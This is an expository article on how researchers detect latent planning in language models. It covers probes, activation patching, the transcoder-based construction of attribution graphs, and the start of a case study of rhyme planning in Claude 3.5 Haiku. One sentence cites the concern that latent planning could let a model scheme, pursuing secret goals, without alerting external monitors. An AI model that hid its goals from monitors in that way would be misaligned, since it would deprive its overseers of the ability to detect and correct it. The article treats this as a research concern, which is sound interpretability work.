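# Tracing planning in language models with feature circuits, and scaling the method to larger models

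## What it means for a language model to plan

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special character such as a line break. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network mainly by adjusting it to predict the next token of existing text. This procedure has no separate step for planning, yet models write rhymes, working code and coherent stories.

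Latent planning, which some papers call implicit planning, takes place in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, and does not appear in its text. The most detailed evidence for it comes from feature circuits, which are graphs of interpretable internal components and the causal links between them. Researchers have used the word "planning" for quite different things, and how much any such evidence proves depends on the definition.

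### Inside a transformer

These models are transformers, which maintain a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. The sum has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in it without much interference. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

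The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which copy information from the residual stream of one token into that of another. MLP layers process information within a single position. Attention can bring a position information from earlier positions but not from later ones. A word the model has not yet written therefore cannot influence its computation, but once the model has computed a guess at that word, attention heads can copy the guess to later positions. For a latent plan to last several tokens, the model must either pass it forward in this way or recompute it at each token.

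MLP layers consist of neurons, units that each output one number. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher cannot read a model's plans directly from its neurons. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder, to re-express a layer's activity in a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active on any input. These units are called features, and each often stands for one recognisable concept. People name features by looking at the texts that activate them most, so the names are rough judgements. A circuit is a set of components, with the causal links between them, that explains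 one behaviour. In a feature circuit, the components are features.

### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model's vector at the end of a line of verse already encodes the next line's rhyme word. She can collect a thousand such vectors, label each with the rhyme word the model went on to write, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new lines, the information is present in the vector. But the probe only reads the vectors and doesn't change the model's computation, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

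To find out whether a model uses information it represents, a researcher has to change something inside the model and watch the output. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting a feature to zero. Steering adds a vector to the activations, or turns chosen features up or down. Activation patching replaces an activation with the matching one from a run on a different prompt. If a line that would have ended in "night" now ends in a rhyme from the other prompt, then the patched activation carried the rhyme and the model used it. But a large enough intervention puts a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and its response is then poor evidence about how it normally works.

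### Two ways to finish a couplet

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give a model the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and expect a second line such as "and hoped that dawn would end the night." A model could produce such a line in two ways. It could improvise, writing plausible words about a frightened woman until the line is nearly over, and only then look for a word that fits the sense and rhymes with "fright". Or it could choose "night" before the line begins and write towards it. Improvising risks reaching a point where no rhyming word makes sense. When it works, the couplet may look the same as a planned one, so the text alone doesn't show which method produced it.

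Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers at the company expected its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise and set out to show that it did not plan. They found instead that it did plan when writing a couplet ending in "rabbit".

A model can also plan openly by writing out its steps in a chain of thought before it answers. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan explicit if it is part of the model's output and implicit if it is part of the hidden activations. A model's explicit plan can differ from its implicit one. The paper cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it. The answer must have influenced the models before they wrote the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

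*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) raises the safety concern that latent planning could let a model scheme (pursue secret goals) without alerting external monitors. Ma and Rui add that behavioural tests alone may underestimate how much models plan.

### Reading future words from activations

The earliest of this work looked for later words in a model's activations without asking whether the model plans. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the vector at "in", transplanted it into the last position of an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model produced "New York City" there too. Ordinary prompts recovered little of this information, so they trained an artificial prompt to recover more. Using this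 prompt, they recovered the tokens after the next one with more than 48% accuracy at some layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens.

That is a lot of information about future tokens in one vector, but the test conditions made it easier to find. Pal and colleagues sampled only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. For the token after that, accuracy ranged from 26% where the model was least confident of its next token to 95% where it was most confident. Some of this foresight may just be knowledge of stock phrases, since "York" is easy to predict once "New" is nearly certain.

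Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why such information is there at all. They set out two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at the current token that is useless now and helpful later. Under breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token simply happen to help with later tokens too. Training could produce either. If ℓ_j is the prediction error at position j, and θ_i stands for the model's weights as used at position i, then the signal that adjusts the weights is

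$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j .$$

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the same position, while those with j > i adjust the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones. Only the j > i terms reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained a model without them, which they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it was.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which the right answer is sometimes a sum of sine functions of the ten preceding inputs. A small network cannot easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each one when its input arrives, even though the result isn't useful until later. Ordinary transformers learned to do this. In one setting their error was 0.016, compared with 0.97 for transformers trained myopically.

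On natural text, by contrast, removing every incentive to prepare for later tokens through myopic training raised a small GPT-2 model's loss by only 0.12, from 3.28 to 3.40 (lower is better). A version that could not look at earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, about 2 points higher. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. They also found that pre-caching mattered more as models grew, up to the largest model they trained, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

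*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a later study of Google's open model Gemma 2, also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It describes linear maps that use the residual stream to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The more a feature looked pre-cached, the less these maps relied on it.

Both results are averages over ordinary text, where the next word seldom depends on a word much further on. This varies by task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's computation before each output shares with later tokens. The shared information fell steadily after the first few tokens in models trained on strings from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models trained to find paths. A couplet is probably more like a path than like average prose, since its end constrains its middle,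 so a model could still plan couplets even if the average effect is small.

Two papers from 2025 made bolder claims. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted properties of the whole response: its length, the number of steps in a solution, the animal that would appear in a story, the option the model would choose after explaining itself, and whether that answer would be right. The probes beat chance on eight models of seven or eight billion parameters, and generally did better on larger models within a family. Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial success of this kind as "response planning".

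In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) also define planning by decodability, explicitly to avoid arguing about whether models plan in a human sense. By their definition, a model plans a paragraph if one can decode information about the paragraph before the model writes it. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph in two ways. First, they transplanted the activations into a copy of the model with an empty context and let it write. Second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a summary vector, which a separate decoder turned into text. On a scale of textual similarity, the transplant scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.20 for writing from an empty context alone. Giving the model the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, so the activations at the break helped reconstruct the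 paragraph about as much as those five tokens did.

Whatever plan the model has for the next paragraph forms late. In a further experiment with Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues decoded activations from tokens around the paragraph break and compared the results with the upcoming paragraph. Similarity averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They describe the model as relatively myopic.

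### Why decoding does not establish planning

Hanna and Ameisen object to the definition itself. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens. But each number follows from the one before, so the model doesn't need to determine 12 in order to write 8. A model that always outputs the same token does no planning either, and its future tokens would be even easier to predict.

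A vector can also contain information that the model doesn't use. If the line break attends strongly to the last word of a line of verse, it will pick up information about the rhyme whether or not any later computation reads it there. Ma and Rui tested this possibility for their own probes and found that, in every model but one, patching the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, even where the probe signal was strong. A flexible probe can also perform some of the computation itself. Pochinkov and colleagues concede that mere correlations might lead one to infer a plan that the model does not have, and they note that a failed probe does not rule a plan out.

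Transplants like those Pal and Pochinkov used are a stronger test than probes, because the model itself has to turn the vector into words. They show that a vector is enough to produce certain words in an empty or unrelated context. In the original run, though, the model can still draw on the whole prompt and may not need that vector.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Dong and colleagues' animal result causally. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Probes at the last token of the prompt again predicted the animal well in some models, including Llama-3-8B, which was also in the original study. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal was stored at that token, the model should have switched to the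 animal from the other prompt. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched, and in most cases the original animal did not change.

This is good evidence that the probes found something the models mostly do not use, though Llama-3-8B responded more than the others. It is weaker evidence that no plan existed anywhere, because the rest of the prompt was unchanged and a model could have recomputed its choice from the earlier tokens.

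### Forward and backward planning

Lindsey and colleagues used the terms forward and backward planning for what they saw in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and Ameisen turned them into two conditions. A model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a planned token or concept that meets both:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that token or concept later, at least one token beyond the next.
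- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to produce a context that licenses the planned token, in other words words that prepare a place for it.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has read "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. For backward planning, the representation would also have to cause the model to write "is". It almost certainly doesn't, because "is" can be predicted after "The capital of Texas" without knowing the capital.

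The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the next word, but the right choice depends on that word's first sound. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model more likely to write "an", both conditions hold. This would be planning only one word ahead, but it has the same structure as writing a couplet towards its rhyme.

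The animal stories look doubtful on both counts. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox." Many animals are small and curious, so those words don't point to a fox in particular, and the model could have picked the animal only when it reached the noun.

Maar and colleagues define the same two terms less strictly. Forward planning means creating representations that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They add a causal requirement only for successful planning, where the representation must contribute causally to the goal token and the words in between must make that token more likely. This is close to Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning itself. Suppose that steering a model towards a new rhyme changes the middle of the line but doesn't make the new rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues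 can call this backward planning, though not successful backward planning, but it fails Hanna and Ameisen's second condition for planning.

The difference in wording also affects what an experimenter can measure. To test whether a context makes a word more likely, an experimenter can remove the word, let the model fill the gap many times, and count how often the word comes back. It is harder to quantify whether a context licenses one word in particular when many others would also fit, as Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge.

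Ma and Rui use two narrower definitions. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing the activation there redirects the model towards a different rhyme. The second definition is stricter, and other sections call such a position a planning site. It covers only forward planning. A model could store its rhyme at the end of the first line and use it only to choose the eighth word after that, and that position would still qualify.

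## How a feature circuit is built

To find out whether a model chose "night" early and wrote towards it, a researcher has to pick out the model's representation of "night" and work out what that representation affected. A feature circuit lets her do both for one prompt and one output token. The circuit studies of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3 both use the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025). Researchers train an auxiliary network to imitate the model's MLP layers, use it to rewrite the model's computation on one prompt as a graph of features, cut the graph down to a readable size, and test it on the original model.

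The method builds on two earlier ones. Researchers used to build circuits from attention heads or neurons, which are polysemantic and therefore hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) built them from features instead. It used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that represent a vector of activations as a few active features and then reconstruct the vector from them. It estimated the effect of one feature on another from gradients, which is fast but approximate. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders instead of SAEs, which made it possible to calculate connections across MLP layers directly. Ameisen and colleagues kept this approach and added features that span several layers, nodes for whatever the transcoder misses, and a pruning step that takes the whole graph into account.

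### Transcoders

Attention is fairly easy to trace. Once a researcher knows how strongly each position attends to each earlier one, the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition. MLP layers are harder, because a feature before the layer affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. With SAEs on both sides of the layer, a researcher can estimate the effect on one input, but the estimate may not hold for the next. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates a feature after it in one experiment. A researcher couldn't tell from this experiment whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

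A transcoder avoids the neurons by imitating the whole layer. If x is the vector that the MLP takes as input, the transcoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of the vector z is one feature's activation. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive activation. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder vector, which is a column of W_dec. The more closely the encoder vector matches x, the higher the feature's activation. The feature contributes its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the output. Transcoders usually have far more features than x has dimensions. The Qwen3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features for each layer.

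Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the transcoder to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the MLP's true output and the imitation. The second is the sparsity loss, the sum of all the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse imitation.

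With a transcoder at every layer, only additions stand between one feature's output and a later feature's input, at least within a single token position. The contribution of feature i in layer l to feature i′ in a later layer l′ is

$$z^{(l,i)} \left( f_{dec}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{enc}^{(l',i')} \right),$$

where f_dec and f_enc are the decoder and encoder vectors. The activation depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt, and this is the general information about the MLP that SAEs could not provide.

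The vectors can also help name features. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small, an early open model, by the embedding (initial vector) of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects European surnames, mostly Polish ones. For features in late layers, the decoder vector is more useful, because it shows which output tokens the feature promotes.

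Transcoder features don't seem harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

### Features that span several layers

The transcoders described so far are per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates one MLP in isolation. Their graphs tend to contain long chains of nearly identical features. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades relative to the rest unless later layers keep amplifying it. A per-layer transcoder represents each round of amplification with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

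They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

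JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and leaves the input unchanged above it. Each feature in a CLT has one encoder vector, as in a per-layer transcoder, but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. A CLT therefore takes more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

The losses have the same two purposes as before:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left( c\, \lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell} \right).$$

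Here y^ℓ is the true MLP output, c is a constant, and W_dec,i joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. Each activation is multiplied by the size of the feature's decoder vectors because the CLT could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its decoders to compensate. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

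One cross-layer feature can replace a chain of per-layer features, which shortens the paths from the prompt to the output. For a single prompt that Ameisen and colleagues graphed both ways, the average path length was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. Shorter paths have fewer steps to interpret and a lower risk that one missing feature will make everything before it untraceable.

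But if the original model really does amplify "Copenhagen" in seven steps, a one-step graph describes the process inaccurately. In the same example, Ameisen and colleagues found that the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this. The choice between the two is partly practical, and the rest of the method works with either. Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits come from a CLT, and Qwen3's come from per-layer transcoders.

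### Rewriting the model for one prompt

Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions produces what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. Its errors compound from layer to layer. The best version for their 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of their test prompts, so a circuit for the replacement model would often explain an output that the original never produced.

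To avoid this, they build a local replacement model, valid for only one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. At each layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, called the error term. They also freeze the normalisation denominators and the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer uses it, and freezing makes this divisor a fixed number.

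The local replacement model now reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt. The match holds by construction, however bad the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. A worse transcoder just leaves more of the computation in the error terms, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but becomes less accurate farther away.

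### Why the contributions add up

Freezing these quantities lets us split any feature's pre-activation, the input to its activation function, exactly into contributions from earlier parts of the graph. For a feature t, the pre-activation is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the residual stream at t's layer and position. The residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and all the layer outputs so far.

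In the local replacement model, each MLP output is a sum of decoder vectors, scaled by their features' activations, plus an error vector. Each attention output is a sum of residual streams from the current and earlier positions, multiplied by fixed matrices and fixed weights, and one can break those residual streams down in the same way. Division by a fixed denominator just rescales everything. If one keeps expanding, the residual stream turns into a long sum in which each term comes from one embedding, one error vector or one active feature. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

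$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t},$$

where h_t is the pre-activation of t and A_{s→t} is the contribution of source s. (If the transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant.) These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph.

With ordinary attention, the effects of earlier features would not simply add, because a change in one feature could also change where a head attends. They would not add with the original MLPs either, because the neurons are nonlinear. The only nonlinearity left is the activation function inside each feature, which is why the sum gives the pre-activation and not the activation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, mentions that the pre-activation is also useful when the feature is inactive, because one can still see which sources pushed it below zero.

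### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the outputs. An output node stands for the score, or logit, of one candidate for the next token. Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges. For an edge from a feature s to a feature t, the weight is the activation of s multiplied by what Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight:

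$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left( W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} \right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} .$$

The source s is at layer ℓ_s and position c_s, and the target t is at layer ℓ_t and position c_t. The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads, so with per-layer transcoders it has only one term. The matrix J describes how a vector travels from the source's position to the target's when attention patterns and denominators are frozen and the vector passes through no other feature. J is a sum over all such routes. A route that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while each attention head on a route multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head writes when it copies a vector.

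A feature at the last word of a line of verse can have an edge to a feature at the line break after it because an attention head carries the first feature's decoder vector to the line break. The size of the edge depends on how strongly the head attended to the word. The edge does not explain why the head attended there.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, too many to compute one at a time. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all the edges into one node. Hanna and Ameisen place the target node's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream, and run the model backwards from there. The frozen quantities and the outputs of the earlier MLPs block the gradient, so it can travel only along the residual stream and through the fixed attention routes. The edge from each earlier node is the dot product of the gradient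 that arrives there and the vector the node writes (the embedding, the error vector, or the decoder vector times the activation). When the target is an output node, they start instead from the vector the model uses to score that token, minus the average of such vectors over the vocabulary.

The older approach was to set each active feature to zero and run the model again. This takes as many runs as there are active features, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* takes a lot of compute even for small models. Finding a feature's incoming edges takes one backward pass, which also adds up over many features. Most features matter little, so Hanna and Ameisen trace only the 7,500 most influential ones. They start from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. With these limits, building a graph takes seconds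 for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

An attribution graph describes one prompt. It would be more useful to know the connections that hold across all prompts, and the part of each virtual weight that runs straight through the residual stream is the same for every prompt. But millions of features share that stream, so many pairs have large weights by accident, even pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They reduce it by scaling each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active together. The corrected weights are easier to interpret, but the correction handles inhibition badly. If one feature always keeps another from activating, the two are never active together, so their real connection can't be distinguished from interference.

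### Measuring influence

An edge records only a direct effect, but a feature may affect the output mostly through other features. A made-up graph with two features shows how to add up these indirect effects. Feature f1 stands for "rhymes with -it". It takes all its input from the embedding of one token and has an activation of 4. Feature f2 stands for "rabbit". The virtual weight from f1 to f2 is 0.5, so f1 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to f2. An error node contributes another 0.5, which brings f2's activation to 2.5. The output, which is the score for the token "rabbit", receives 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 directly from f1 and 2.5 × 0.48 = 1.2 from f2.

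Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total going into the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. In the example, f2 takes 0.8 of its input from f1 and 0.2 from the error node, and the output takes 0.5 from each feature. They put these shares into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The entries of A give the strengths of paths with one step, those of A² the total for paths with two steps, and so on, so the total over all paths is

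$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms, because edges never run in a circle. The output's row in B gives the total influence of every node on the output:

| Node | Paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 × 0.5 through f1, and 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 through f1 and f2 | 0.9 |
| f1, "rhymes with -it" | 0.5 directly, and 0.8 × 0.5 through f2 | 0.9 |
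| f2, "rabbit" | 0.5 directly | 0.5 |
| Error node | 0.2 × 0.5 through f2 | 0.1 |

The two features have equal direct influence, but f1 matters more because f2 gets most of its input from f1. When a graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average a node's influence over them, weighting each output by its token's probability.

Influence has no sign because it is calculated from absolute values. A feature that suppresses "rabbit" has the same influence as one that promotes it equally strongly, and two contributions that cancel out both look important. High influence is therefore a reason to examine a feature, and the original edges show whether its effect is positive or negative.

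### Replacement and completeness scores

If one follows the inputs of any node backwards, every path ends either at an embedding, which belongs to the prompt, or at an error node, where the explanation stops. The replacement score is the share of the total influence that comes from embeddings:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\text{influence of embeddings}}{\text{influence of embeddings} + \text{influence of error nodes}} .$$

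In the example it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so nine tenths of what feeds into the output traces back to the prompt through features a person can examine.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs instead. It is the fraction of them that comes from features or embeddings and not from error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence, with the output itself counting as 1. In the example, f1 and the output have no error inputs, while f2 gets 0.8 of its input from a feature. The score is

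$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 1}{0.9 + 0.5 + 1} \approx 0.96 .$$

The difference between the two scores grows with the length of the paths, because only completeness gives partial credit for a chain that breaks off halfway. If a chain has five steps from embedding to output and each node gets a tenth of its input from an error node, every node is 90% explained, so completeness is 0.9. The replacement score is the fraction of the output that traces all the way back to the prompt, which is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

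This probably explains part of the difference Ameisen and colleagues found between the two kinds of transcoder. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, completeness was almost equal, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The per-layer graphs have longer paths, so similar errors at each step lower the replacement score more. For a claim about planning, the replacement score is the stricter test, since such a claim usually needs an unbroken chain from the first line of a poem to a word in the second. Neither score measures whether the original model uses the same mechanism, because both describe only the local replacement model.

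### Pruning and grouping

A full attribution graph is far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the total. In the example, the four influences add up to 2.4. The embedding and f1 make up only 75% of that, so f2 is kept too and the error node is removed. They then score each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

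Pruning discards real parts of the explanation, and the scores reflect this loss if one counts the discarded nodes as errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default of 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and 70% left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. There is no natural threshold, and Ameisen and colleagues say they chose theirs by hand to keep graphs a manageable size.

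A researcher still has to name the remaining nodes, many of which have nearly the same function. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a similar prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three separate features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. For an acronym, only the first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so a researcher can merge them into one group, called a supernode. The supernode for "Digital" leads to one for saying "D". That supernode and its counterparts for "Analytics" and "Group" lead to one for saying "DAG", which leads to the output.

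Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge between two supernodes by averaging the share of input that each feature in the target gets from the features in the source. The average gives more weight to target features that get more of their input from outside their own supernode. Grouping features into supernodes is a matter of judgement. They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They also put a feature with mixed meanings into a supernode if one of its meanings fits. For example, the supernode for Michael Jordan in another of their circuits includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

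The simple diagrams in papers on planning are the result of all these steps. A label such as "rabbit" may cover several features, each with a narrower or messier meaning, and the diagram usually leaves out many nodes that remained after pruning. Such a diagram is best read as a hypothesis about the original model.

### Testing the circuit in the original model

To test the hypothesis, researchers go back to the original model, change the features in question and see whether the consequences match the graph. With per-layer transcoders this is simple. If z is the vector of activations at some position and z′ is the same vector with, say, the "rabbit" feature set to zero, they add

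$$\Delta = W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

to the MLP's output and let the model continue. Everything else in the MLP's output stays, including whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

For such a test, the made-up graph predicts that if f1 drops from 4 to 0, f2 keeps only the 0.5 from the error node, and the output falls from 2.4 to 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. This 90% loss matches f1's influence of 0.9, but only if f2 stays active. If f2 has a threshold of 1, it switches off and the output falls to zero. In a real model, the prediction can also fail because the graph treats the error term as a constant, although it stands for computation in the original model that may depend on the rhyme.

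Cross-layer features complicate interventions because each one writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2 may already cause part of what happens in layer 3, so adding the feature's contribution at both layers could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range should be after the change, and hold them at those values. After that range, the model runs normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen in their experiments.

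Some of the graph's predictions then hold automatically. Within the chosen range, the direct effect of one feature on another must agree with the graph, because both come from the same vectors and frozen attention. If the graph has feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will weaken B whether or not the original model works that way. Only the effects on C and the word are informative. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the effect on the model's actual output as the most important evidence. They also fixed their labels and supernodes before running the interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

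In one of their tests, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because a memorised pairing of Dallas with Austin would not explain the switch to California's capital.

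Other results matched expectations only partly. In Haiku's circuit for 36 + 59, separate paths handle the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The tens digit stayed at 9 both times, which supports the separation into two paths, even though the last digit was not the predicted one in the second case.

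Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little, so researchers commonly set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. In the acronym circuit, reversing the sign of the single feature for a second letter "A" had only a minor effect on "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues had to set it to minus five times its normal value to get a clear effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working unless the intervention overcompensates. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Such interventions can show that a group of features pushes the model towards a word, but they are poor evidence of how much of that push the features normally supply.

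## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues studied planning by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes one couplet. Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The prompt was the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". When the researchers took the most likely token at every step, the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

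Much of the important activity in Haiku occurred at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, in which case features for words that rhyme with "grab it" and features for words that make sense after "starving" would combine at the end of the second line to favour "rabbit".

### The path to "rabbit"

The graph traces back from the output "rabbit". Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features at the line break for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features have positive edges to features at "starving" that make the model output "rabbit". The full graph is messier and includes features that promote earlier sounds in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

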